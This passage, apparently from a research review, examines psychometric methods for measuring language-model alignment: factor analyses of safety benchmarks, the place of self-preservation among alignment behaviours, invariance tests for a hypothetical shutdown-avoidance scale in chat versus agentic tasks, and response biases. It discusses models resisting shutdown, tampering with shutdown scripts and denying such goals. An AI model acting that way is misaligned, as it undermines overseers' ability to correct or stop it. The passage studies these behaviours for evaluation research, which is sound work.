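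The group factors were often too unreliable to use. In the bifactor model, the general factor had a reliability of .85 in held-out data. Reliability was .68 for the instruction-following factor and .62 for the mathematics factor, but below .30 for the other four. A researcher could learn little from such scores about a language model's specific strength in graduate-level science.

The general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, while the instruction-following factor depended on how developers had tuned the language model and hardly at all on its size. When entries were ranked by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, only one entry from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% of them stayed in the top 10%. Many of the 4,287 entries are modified copies of the same few language models, so they provide less evidence than that many independent models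 would.

### One factor in 37 alignment behaviours

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) makes the most direct case for a general alignment factor. Petrova and Burden tested 24 language models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, privacy protection, power-seeking and strategic deception. In many scenarios, the pressure increases over several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing the financial projections of a business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user cites past success in raising money. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

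Petrova and Burden found that, across language models, 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of .54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. In a parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random data, only the first was larger than chance would produce. They also report a Cronbach's alpha of .978 and conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, like general intelligence in people.

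The alpha adds little to the argument, because 37 indicators with an average correlation of .54 will always have an alpha of about .98, however they are grouped. Parallel analysis is also a weak test for group factors with only 24 language models as respondents. Random data for 24 models and 37 behaviours produced a first component with an eigenvalue (its variance, in units of one behaviour) as high as 5.34. In the real data, only 14.7 of the 37 units of variance remained for all the other components after the first, so sizeable group factors could easily have gone undetected.

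Petrova and Burden did not fit a bifactor model, which would have had 111 parameters for 24 respondents. Their 60.2% is therefore neither omega hierarchical nor explained common variance. As the example with nine invented indicators showed, the first component can be considerably larger than the general factor.

The component itself also has several possible explanations, one of which is capability. Component scores correlated at .72 with an index of general capability for the 19 language models that had one, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about .39 to .88. Petrova and Burden point out that this leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained. If capability is related to the behaviours only through the general factor, controlling for capability would reduce the average correlation between behaviours from .54 to about .36, leaving a smaller common factor.

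Training could also produce a general factor. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may work on many aspects of alignment at once. A developer that invests heavily in safety would then produce language models that score high on everything, even if honesty and resistance to manipulation depended on separate dispositions. Three of the top four language models came from Anthropic, and Mistral's three models ranked last.

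The judge's influence is harder to rule out. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every behaviour, so the design has many traits but only one method. If the judge gives higher marks to careful, warm or well-organized answers, language models that write this way will score higher on all 37 behaviours. The data can't separate that effect from a general alignment factor.

Petrova and Burden did check the judge in other ways. On about 450 transcripts, its scores correlated at .77 with those of GPT-5.2 and .72 with those of Gemini 3 Pro, and it showed almost no favouritism towards other Claude models. On 50 transcripts, its scores correlated at .84 with the average human rating. These correlations are across transcripts, so they mostly show that the judges can tell good answers from bad ones, not whether a judge's impression of a language model's style carries over from one behaviour to the next. Humans and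 the judge seldom agreed on which faults an answer had, even when they gave it similar scores. That could happen if the judge scores an overall impression, though unclear criteria could have the same effect.

A better test would have different judges score different behaviours. If pairs of behaviours scored by different judges still correlated at .54 on average, one judge's taste could not explain the correlation. If the average fell to .40, the difference of .14 would be an estimate of the judge effect. Some of the judges would have to be human, since AI judges may share tastes, as Contreras's results for responsiveness suggest.

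### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reached a different conclusion with a larger sample. They estimated scores for 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks and factor-analysed them. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of .32. The chi-square was about 290, whereas it would average 20 if the one-factor model were correct. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, and three explained 77% with a CFI of .97.

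The three factors were labeled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlated at only .01, so they could not both load substantially on a general factor. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at .65.

The choice of indicators explains part of the disagreement with Petrova and Burden. One of the eight benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores had correlations between −.67 and −.77 with two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests, because language models that refuse more tend to refuse both kinds. None of the 37 behaviours is specifically about unnecessary refusal, and leaving it out makes a set of tests look more as if it measures a single factor.

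Tests that measure only refusal of harmful requests may well have a single factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed responses to one multilingual set of harmful prompts and found that the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the next. This is compatible with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' three factors, since refusal is only one of them.

The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the finding of at least two dimensions as robust. One form of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When they fitted factor models directly to the 5,055 individual questions, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters also favoured two.

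There is a further reason to doubt the third factor, which becomes visible when the benchmarks are listed with their scoring methods.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How responses are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
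| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity measure | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | String matching | Contextual harm |

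The third factor consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, in which a program looks for set phrases. A language model that declines in unusual words could lose points on both, and one that apologizes before complying could gain points on both. The third factor may therefore be a method effect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss this overlap, so this is an inference from their list of scoring methods.

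The rest of the table fits that reading too. Five benchmarks test whether language models refuse harmful requests. The three that use a language model as judge fall under one factor, and the other two fall under the remaining factors. But the first factor can be explained without a method effect, because a general readiness to refuse explains why OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction. The third factor could also be a coincidence. If the eight benchmarks fell at random into one group of four and two pairs, the two string-matched benchmarks would form a pair about 7% of the time.

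An easy way to test whether the third factor reflects a separate construct would be to rescore the existing AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses with a language model as judge. If AdvBench then loaded on the same factor as the other refusal benchmarks, the third factor would have been mostly a product of string matching. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC still loaded together on their own factor, the case for a separate construct would be much stronger.

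### Where self-preservation falls

Self-preservation, the behaviour closest to a goal of avoiding shutdown, was the only one of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours to load negatively on the first component (−.113). With 24 language models, the 95% interval for a correlation of that size is about −.49 to .30, so the loading is indistinguishable from zero.

Petrova and Burden interpret the negative loading to mean that better-aligned language models show less self-preservation, but their scoring guide implies the reverse. In the guide's example, a user asks whether the language model would want its kill switch removed, and an answer that clearly supports keeping the switch scores 5. High scores therefore mean less self-preservation, so a negative loading would mean that language models with better scores on the other measures showed slightly more self-preservation.

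The example also suggests a possible method effect. It is a request for an opinion about shutdown, like a questionnaire item, whereas many of the other scenarios test what a language model does under pressure. That difference alone might separate self-preservation from the other behaviours. Low reliability could also separate it, and Petrova and Burden don't report reliabilities for individual behaviours.

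Self-preservation also stood apart in a study with a very different design. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompts, examples or further training to strengthen one trait at a time in three language models. The resulting 73 to 89 altered versions of each model served as the respondents. An exploratory analysis of 19 traits produced three factors that were very similar across the three models. The first grouped power-seeking with narcissism and sycophancy, the second contrasted care for users with punitiveness, and the third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Self-preservation had an average loading of at most .07 in absolute value on each factor.

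This design removes some explanations for Petrova and Burden's general factor. Every version in an analysis came from the same original language model, so differences between developers could not create a common factor, and large differences in capability were less likely to create one. One AI judge again did all the scoring, yet three factors emerged, so using a single judge doesn't always produce a single factor. However, the results don't rule out a general factor, because Hunter and colleagues used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to divide a general factor among them. They also chose which traits to strengthen, which affects how the traits vary together.

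Training the language models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standardized units on average, and training them in rule-based ethics raised it by .57, so the self-preservation measure was not simply noise either. A network of traits would produce direct effects like these without a general factor. The near-zero loading is also an average over three language models, and self-preservation did not belong to the same factor in all three, so stronger loadings in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

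Under all these readings, a high score for general alignment is little evidence that a language model would accept being shut down. Researchers studying shutdown avoidance therefore have to measure it separately, with several indicators and more than one method.

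## Testing measurement invariance across contexts and groups of models

Even with several good indicators of shutdown avoidance, researchers need to assume measurement invariance to compare scores across contexts. This means that the indicators relate to the goal in the same way in each context. Without this assumption, if language models score higher in agentic tasks than in chat, their goal of avoiding shutdown may be stronger in agentic tasks, or a goal of the same strength may produce higher scores there. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) formally define measurement invariance as the condition that, among respondents with the same strength of the construct, scores have the same distribution in every group.

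Tests of invariance start from an equation for each indicator *j* in each group *g*:

score(*j*, *g*) = intercept(*j*, *g*) + loading(*j*, *g*) × construct + residual(*j*, *g*)

The intercept is the expected score when the construct is at zero, and the loading is how much the expected score rises when the construct is one unit stronger. A group can be a context or a set of language models, such as those from one developer.

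Suppose a shutdown-avoidance scale consists of four decisions. In chat, the researcher describes each decision and asks what the language model would do. In agentic tasks, it faces the same decisions while it works. Each score is the percentage of runs in which it chooses to stay in operation. Goal strength in chat has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each decision's average chat score equals its intercept. The last two columns show two ways scores could be higher in agentic tasks.

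| Decision | Loading | Average in chat | Agentic average if the goal is stronger | Agentic average if one intercept shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a scheduled shutdown | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Hand over to a replacement | 8 | 30 | 38 | 30 |
| Leave a shutdown script alone | 12 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| Stop partway through a task | 10 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
| **Whole scale** | | 22.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

The scale average could rise by 10 points for either of two reasons. The goal could be one standard deviation stronger, which would raise each score by its loading. Or only the intercept for continuing with unfinished tasks could have shifted, so that language models do this more often even though the goal is no stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro's misguided attempt to finish its main task would have this effect. We can distinguish the two cases by comparing scores on the separate decisions, but not by comparing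 scale averages.

### The levels of invariance

Researchers test invariance in steps, each of which requires more parameters to be equal. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) sets out what researchers can compare at each level. The last column applies the levels to the shutdown scale.

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare | What a failure suggests |
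|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators depend on which factors | Nothing numerical | The scale measures something different or additional in one context |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Covariances and regression slopes | Some decisions reflect the goal more strongly in one context |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average goal strength | The context shifts some answers at the same goal strength |
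| Strict | Residual variances as well | Nothing further about the goal | Scores are noisier in one context |

With metric invariance, a researcher can test whether shutdown avoidance rises more steeply with capability in agentic tasks than in chat. Testing whether it is stronger on average in agentic tasks requires scalar invariance. Agentic tasks may well fail the test for strict invariance, since long sequences of actions can vary a lot between runs. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this test because comparisons between factors don't depend on it. The test still matters for correlations between raw scores, because extra noise weakens them.

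A factor has no natural unit or zero point, so these tests can detect only some differences. If every loading were half as large in agentic tasks, the results would look the same as if the language models' goals varied half as much there. The metric test therefore compares the ratios between loadings. For the same reason, requiring four loadings to be equal across contexts adds only three constraints, and the same is true of four intercepts.

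### Comparing the fit of each step

The factor models are nested, meaning each adds constraints to the previous one. If the constraints are correct, adding them should hardly worsen the fit. The traditional test checks whether chi-square rises by more than chance would explain, but chi-square depends heavily on sample size. A mismatch that adds 4 to chi-square with 50 language models would add about 40 with 500. The 5% threshold for three constraints is 7.8, so the same mismatch would probably go undetected in the small study and almost certainly be detected in the large one.

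Many researchers therefore look at how much the fit indices change. Leitgöb and colleagues give a fall of about .01 in the CFI as the usual limit. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* also allows a rise of .015 in the RMSEA, and a change in the SRMR of .030 at the metric step and .010 at the scalar step. It adds that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs. The limits come from simulations in which statisticians knew whether invariance held. They are rules of thumb for similar data, and they don't measure how much a violation would bias a particular comparison.

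The limits can also conflict. *Vibe coding with preservice teachers* tested whether a scale of intentions to use AI worked the same way before and after a course. At the scalar step, the CFI fell by .015, which exceeded its limit, but the RMSEA rose by only .005, which was within its limit. The study concluded that scalar invariance did not hold. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* allowed the CFI to change by .02, so the same drop in CFI would have been acceptable there. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that studies reporting alternatives to chi-square tended to report higher levels of invariance.

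### What a failure means for goals

Unequal intercepts need not reflect a response bias, and unequal loadings or a different pattern of factors need not reflect a different goal.

A real second goal can produce any of these failures. Suppose language models also have a goal of finishing their task, which affects the fourth decision only in agentic work. If the goal is equally strong in all the models, it raises that decision's intercept. If its strength varies and correlates with shutdown avoidance, the decision's loading changes. If its strength varies independently of shutdown avoidance and the goal affects several decisions, a second factor appears.

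Unequal loadings can also arise when the goal is the same. Scores can't fall below 0%, so if nearly all language models accept shutdown in chat, differences in their goals barely affect the scores. If the probability of resisting follows an S-shaped logistic curve, the slope is about five times steeper where language models resist in 50% of runs than where they resist in 5%. A linear factor model would give the two contexts very different loadings, even though the same curve describes both. Researchers can check for this by fitting a factor model designed for yes-or-no outcomes.

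Training on particular test items can also break invariance. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) describes two experiments in which some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind a type of visual puzzle. Those participants then did better on the puzzles than their intelligence predicted, and invariance between them and the control group failed badly. Developers could cause the same problem by training language models on shutdown scenarios that resemble some of the test items. Scores on those items would fall further than any change in the goal would predict.

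*Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a causal question and recommends drawing a graph of what might affect each indicator. For the shutdown scale, the graph would include the goal, the context, any competing goal and any training on similar items. A failed test shows that the context affects the scores other than through the strength of the goal, but it doesn't identify how.

### Partial invariance and approximate methods

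If one decision fails, the researcher can give it a separate intercept or loading in each context and keep the others equal, which is called partial invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues report a common recommendation that at least two indicators should have equal loadings and intercepts. A few studies found partial invariance insufficient for sound comparisons, but a more recent set of simulations found it sufficient under various conditions. According to Putnick and Bornstein, about a third of published tests report partial invariance.

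In the example with one shifted intercept, letting the fourth decision's intercept differ would correctly show that the average goal strength had not changed. But this method depends on choosing the right intercepts to hold equal. Suppose the four scores rise by 10, 8, 12 and 0 in agentic tasks. The goal may be one standard deviation stronger while the fourth intercept has fallen by 10, or the goal may be unchanged while the other three intercepts have risen. Both explanations fit perfectly. Most researchers would prefer the first because only one intercept changes, but that assumes biases affect only a minority of the decisions. A habit that affects most of a questionnaire violates this assumption.

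Approximate methods relax the requirement of exact equality. One Bayesian method assumes that differences in loadings and intercepts are small and centred on zero. In an example from Leitgöb and colleagues, the differences have a variance of .01, and so a standard deviation of .1, which means about 95% of them should be within .2 of zero. The method works best with many groups and many small differences that cancel out. When a difference is large and systematic, for example because developers have trained models to give denials in chat answers, the method can distort the estimates by pulling the deviating values towards the average.

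Another method, alignment, keeps the fit of the configural model and searches for the factor means and variances that minimize non-invariance. It assumes that most loadings and intercepts are equal and a few differ, so it has the same ambiguity as partial invariance.

Some researchers consider exact invariance too strict a requirement. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses an index of emancipative values created by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who rejects strict invariance as a condition for comparing countries. Another analysis cited in *GYROval* found that only one component of the index was invariant across countries. Since a human survey index does not meet this requirement, researchers should not have to show that language models' scores meet it before learning anything from them. But a claim that goals are stronger in agentic tasks compares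 means, so it should be supported by some argument that differences in intercepts did not produce the result.

### The same language models in every context

When researchers run the same language models in both chat and agentic tasks, the two sets of scores are not independent. A standard comparison of groups would treat 50 language models in two contexts as 100 respondents and ignore the correlation between each language model's results in the two contexts. A repeated-measures factor model instead analyses each language model's eight scores together, with one factor for each context and a correlation between the factors. Padgett's *A Tutorial on Cross Wave Invariance* describes the equivalent for people who answer the same questionnaire in several waves.

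The residuals for the same decision should also be free to correlate across contexts. A language model may be unusually reluctant to edit scripts, for example, which would affect its decision about the shutdown script in both contexts. Omitting these correlations makes the goal look more stable than it is. Suppose every standardized loading is .70 and the goal factors in the two contexts correlate at .40. Scores for different decisions then correlate across contexts at .70 × .40 × .70 = .20. If something specific to each decision adds another .20, scores for the same decision correlate at .40. A factor model without correlated residuals would attribute all of this correlation to the goal and estimate the correlation between the factors at about .50 instead of .40.

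With four decisions in two contexts, there are 8 means and 36 variances and covariances to explain. The configural model has 15 degrees of freedom, the metric model 18, the scalar model 21 and the strict model 25.

Repeated measurement also makes comparisons of means more precise. If goal strength correlates at .80 between contexts, the average difference across 50 language models has a standard error of about .09 standard deviations, ignoring measurement error. Treating the contexts as independent groups would increase it to .20.

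Each context should have its own new conversation, to avoid the carry-over that Kocielnik and colleagues found with sycophancy.

Comparisons between developers involve different language models, so the ordinary test for independent groups is appropriate. Sühr and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can't take invariance between language models for granted. A widely used knowledge test contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training on law would raise a language model's average score without making it more capable in general. The law questions would then have higher intercepts for language models with that training.

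When there are too few language models to fit a separate factor model for each developer, researchers can fit one factor model to all of them and add the developer as a predictor. If the developer still predicts the score for a decision after accounting for goal strength, that decision's intercept differs between developers. The standard version of this method assumes that loadings are equal across developers, so it can't test whether they are.

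### Equal measurement with different goal levels

Leitgöb and colleagues stress that invariance does not mean equal scores. In the example with a stronger goal, all loadings and intercepts are the same in both contexts, so full scalar invariance holds even though the goal is on average one standard deviation stronger in agentic tasks. This would imply that the agentic setting strengthens the goal itself, perhaps because the stakes seem higher. A developer who relied on chat results would underestimate how often language models resist shutdown.

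A response bias can produce the same result if it affects every decision in proportion to its loading. Suppose the goal is equally strong in both contexts, but training lowers the four chat scores by 10, 8, 12 and 10 points. Scalar invariance would hold perfectly, and the goal would appear one standard deviation weaker in chat. Even if training lowered every score by 10 points, only two decisions would deviate from this pattern, by 2 points each, which a small study could easily miss. Passing the scalar test therefore rules out biases that affect some decisions disproportionately, but not a general tendency to deny the goal.

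Invariance also does not establish whether the same language models score high in both contexts. The loadings and intercepts could be identical while the two goal factors correlated at only .20. A language model one standard deviation above average on the goal factor in chat would then have an expected score only .20 standard deviations above average in agentic tasks. Scores would be comparable across contexts, but chat scores would poorly predict which language models avoid shutdown in agentic tasks. To count as a lasting tendency across situations, a goal must show a high correlation between contexts as well as invariance.

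Orderly factors also do not show that a scale measures anything meaningful. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, people answered questionnaires about the nonsense word "gavagai" and about made-up adjectives, and their answers were still highly structured and consistent. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* compared people who answered questions about the meaning of life with people who answered questions about gavagai, and invariance failed severely. The test can therefore detect that two groups understood a scale differently, but a scale that is equally meaningless in both contexts might pass.

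*Measure of Emotional Episodes with Music (MEEM)* studied emotional responses to music by measuring five constructs across several vignettes that deliberately varied the situation. All five constructs passed the configural test, three passed the metric test and none passed the scalar test. The researchers had expected scalar invariance to fail because the vignettes would change the intercepts. But if the factor means were free to vary, vignettes that only made an emotion stronger would not have made it fail. The results therefore suggest that the vignettes changed responses to some items more than a change in the emotion could explain.

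### Human questionnaires given to language models

Most invariance tests on language models have been about whether personality questionnaires work the same way for them as for people. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each playing 100 personas. In a factor model with three subfactors per trait, the CFI averaged .90 for people but at most .61 for any of the language models. No factor model fitted the language models' answers acceptably, so the researchers could not go on to compare loadings or intercepts. Cronbach's alpha did not reveal this problem, since it was at least .90 for GPT-4, compared with .87 for people.

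In the 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues found that the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness among 470 people but .25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. The trait therefore accounted for 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item but only 6% in GPT-4's. This difference is weaker evidence than it appears because the runs came from one language model with no personas, and 18 of the 60 items had to be dropped because the answers never varied. The two loadings also come from separate component analyses, so the component labelled open-mindedness in GPT-4 may not correspond to the human one.

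*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The study used one questionnaire on six broad traits and another on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. For the broad traits, the expected factor model fitted the human data poorly (CFI .75), gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and failed to converge for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so no factor analysis was possible. An exploratory analysis of the other two language models found a first factor made up almost entirely of reverse-scored items, which suggests that the direction of the wording affected the answers more than the content did.

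A researcher who looked only at ordinary scale scores might have reported a safety problem, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage. But its honesty-humility scores correlated positively with all four dark traits (.40 or .41), whereas in people these correlations were negative (−.33 to −.57). GPT-4's correlations were also negative (−.22 to −.24), and a researcher could have taken them as evidence of validity, even though its answers had no interpretable factor structure.

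These three studies used personas or repeated runs as respondents. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 244 language models from 49 families, which is closer to what a study of differences in goals would need. The researchers first selected the most suitable of five Big Five questionnaires and adapted its items for language models. Four of the five traits still correlated at .92 or more and effectively merged into one. Differences between language models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Instruction-tuned versions scored higher on socially desirable traits than base versions, but because the five-factor structure didn't hold, that shift can't be interpreted as a change in five human traits.

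Contreras's human and AI judges agreed fairly well on several differences in how language models behave. A questionnaire may fail to capture these differences, so the 3% does not show that the models behave almost identically.

The clearest sign of a response habit comes from a study by Meyer and colleagues, summarized in *GYROval*, that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 instruction-tuned language models. Average agreement with items worded in one direction correlated with agreement with oppositely worded items at −.69 to −.82 in people, but at .61 to .81 in language models. Models that agreed more with statements of a trait also tended to agree more with statements of its opposite. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

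Together, these results make it unsafe to interpret a language model's score on a human questionnaire as a measure of a human trait. They don't show that a scale would lack invariance between chat and agentic tasks, because a set of questions could measure something quite unlike a human trait and still measure it the same way in both contexts.

### Prompts, languages and apparent stakes

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls for invariance tests across language models, languages and deployment settings. No published study appears to have run the full sequence of tests on a goal scale, either between chat and agentic tasks or between settings that look like tests and settings that look like real use. Recent work on prompts and languages mostly compares answers or average scores, which can show shifts between contexts but not whether factor loadings are equal.

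Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave 13 small language models five personas and varied the prompt without changing its meaning. In most of the models, changing the task instruction or the symbols for the answer options affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of items, meaning-preserving changes accounted for more of the explained variation than the personas did. A researcher comparing chat with agentic tasks would therefore need to keep the response format as similar as possible, or they might mistake its effects for effects of the context.

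Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine language models in Chinese and English (*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*). Switching language raised some of a model's scores and lowered others. Scores for respect for authority and social dominance tended to be higher in Chinese, while scores for fairness and agreeableness tended to be lower. The models' values may depend on the language, or the translated items may have different intercepts.

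*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) allows a rough check. It gave GPT-4o several measures of social stigma in both languages. In Chinese, one subscale was .50 points higher, two other measures were .07 and .24 higher, and another was .02 lower. If a single attitude had become stronger and every measure were invariant, the changes would be proportional to the loadings. A measure that barely changed while another rose by half a point would then have to be almost unrelated to the attitude. Item or scale effects seem more likely, but testing this requires loadings, which can't be estimated from one language model.

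Missing answers also complicate the comparison. In Shao and colleagues' study, language models failed to give a valid answer to 17.2% of items in English and 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the rates were 34.1% in English and 6.5% in Chinese. If models refuse mainly the questions they would have scored high on, the average of the remaining answers will be too low in the context with more refusals. The same problem would arise with a shutdown scale if models declined to answer questions in chat but had to make the corresponding decisions in agentic tasks. The researcher would have to treat refusals as a separate result instead of dropping them from the average.

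## Experiments that tell a response artefact from a second construct

A language model's tendency to agree with any statement distorts its answers to a questionnaire about goals, but a researcher studying how compliant language models are might want to measure that tendency. Campbell and Fiske thought that a response habit unwanted by one tester could be a trait that another wants to measure. Their examples were agreeing, taking extreme positions and describing oneself in socially desirable terms.

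A factor model can show that part of the variance in questionnaire scores is specific to questionnaires, but not whether that part is an artefact or a second disposition. Psychologists have had this problem with the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, which has five positively worded and five negatively worded statements. Early factor analyses put the two sets on separate factors, which some researchers labelled self-confidence and self-deprecation. Others see one trait plus an effect of wording. According to *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales*, researchers have tried to settle the matter in hundreds of studies over more than 50 years. In *Validation of Rosenberg self-esteem scale among Norwegian adolescents*, two factors fitted the answers, but the researchers could not conclude whether a method effect was the reason.

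Experiments can provide evidence that model fit cannot. At least three kinds would help with language models.

| Test | Expected result for a format artefact | Expected result for a second disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the items or options | Answers keep favouring the same end of the scale or the same option | Answers reverse along with the meaning |
| Predict behaviour outside the method | The component predicts only scores from the same format | The component predicts behaviour measured in another way |
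| Change the training | Answers change while behaviour stays the same | Answers and related behaviour change together, separately from the first construct |

### Reversing the items

Suppose a questionnaire contains the statements "I would try to avoid being shut down" and "I would accept being shut down". The first is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, and the second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less. A language model with a strong goal of avoiding shutdown should agree with the first and disagree with the second, but one that tends to give high ratings whatever the statement says will agree with both.

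Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this contrast into a test. If *m* is the midpoint of the response scale, *θ* the trait and *b* the bias towards one end of the scale, a respondent's average answers should be:

- forward-keyed items: *θ* + *b*
- reverse-keyed items: 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model with a trait level of 4 and a bias of .5 would average 4.5 on forward items and 2.5 on reverse items. Half the difference between the averages is 1, which is how far the trait level is above the midpoint of 3. Half their sum is 3.5, which is above the midpoint by .5, the size of the bias.

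The same equations give the covariance of the two averages across respondents:

Cov(forward, reverse) = Cov(*θ* + *b*, −*θ* + *b*) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)

The correlation between the averages is therefore negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in the bias, and positive if they differ more in the bias. If trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to average out random error, the correlation is *ρ* = [Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)] / [Var(*b*) + Var(*θ*)]. Rearranging gives the bias share, Var(*b*) / [Var(*b*) + Var(*θ*)] = (1 + *ρ*) / 2.

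The sign of the result is correct whether or not *θ* and *b* are independent, because the two terms containing Cov(*θ*, *b*) cancel. This matters because a language model with a stronger goal of avoiding shutdown may also answer in a more biased way. Such a dependence would still push the estimated share further from one half.

Meyer and colleagues applied the test to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They gave each item to 56 language models in a new conversation and used existing answers from 20,993 people. The formula converts the correlations reported earlier (.61 to .81 for language models and −.69 to −.82 for people) into bias shares of 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for people.

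The correlations are still between .55 and .74 without the five language models that gave the same answer to every item. Negation does not explain the result either, since using only reverse-keyed items without negation hardly changed the correlations. Among the 46 open-weight language models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary language models had weaker positive correlations, but ten is too few for a separate conclusion.

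The 81–90% is a share of the differences between language models, so it depends on how much the models differ in the trait as well as on how biased they are. The models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the proprietary models were typically about as biased as the typical person, although some of the apparent bias in one person's answers is random error. If models differed very little in shutdown avoidance, even a modest bias could likewise account for most of the variance in a shutdown questionnaire.

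### What reversal cannot detect

A reversal test detects a preference for one end of the scale, but not a preference for the answer that sounds best. A language model trained to deny any wish to survive would disagree with "I would try to avoid being shut down" and agree with "I would accept being shut down". Its answers would reverse with the meaning, so the denial would enter the equations as a low trait score. Meyer and colleagues point out that social desirability would appear in their analysis as trait variance. They also found some language models were biased towards high answers and others towards low ones, so a shared habit of agreeing cannot be the whole explanation.

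Reverse-keyed items can add method effects of their own. *How does item wording affect participants' responses in Likert scale?* compared versions of a student burnout questionnaire. The reliability of the main trait was .92 or .93 when all the items were worded in the same direction, but only .65 in the original mixed version. Part of that drop may come from removing a response bias that had inflated the higher figures. But people may also misread reversed items, or a reversed item may not mean quite the opposite of the original. For instance, an AI could accept shutdown and still mildly prefer to avoid it.

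The bias was fairly stable within each language model, more so within one questionnaire than between questionnaires and choice tasks. Someone who uses language models to rate essays might well want to measure this bias as a trait, but it is a poor candidate for a goal because it does not depend on what the items are about.

### Reversing the options in choice tasks

Response artefacts can affect choices as well as ratings. If the risky lottery is always option B, a preference for risk and a preference for the letter B produce the same choices. Researchers can separate the two by listing the risky lottery as option A in half of the problems.

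A test whose items are all keyed in the same direction can look highly reliable because of response bias. Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in each item, bias for 50% and random error for 40%. Two items keyed in the same direction correlate at .10 + .50 = .60. After reverse scoring, two items keyed in opposite directions correlate at .10 − .50 = −.40. Ten forward-keyed items have a Cronbach's alpha of .94. With five forward and five reversed items, the average correlation between items is .04 and alpha is .32, although the language models and their traits are the same.

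Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments, including the five Big Five scales and a set of risk-taking measures. An instrument's share of reversed items correlated with the average correlation between its items at −.95 for language models and −.41 for people. With few or no reversed items, alpha for language models was between .85 and .96. With balanced items, consistency fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −.52 on one choice task.

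Only three of the 29 instruments were choice tasks, and all three were short text problems with labelled options. In one of them, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so the task cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of gains versus losses. It is unknown whether agentic tasks have a similar bias, but a shutdown scenario that always lists staying in operation first could not separate a preference for staying in operation from a preference for the first option.

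The self-preservation rate of Migliarini and colleagues already has a reversal built in, because a language model scores only if it switches its recommendation when it switches roles. A model that always recommends keeping the old system therefore scores zero. This rules out a general preference for keeping or replacing systems as the explanation for a high rate, but not a habit of arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns.

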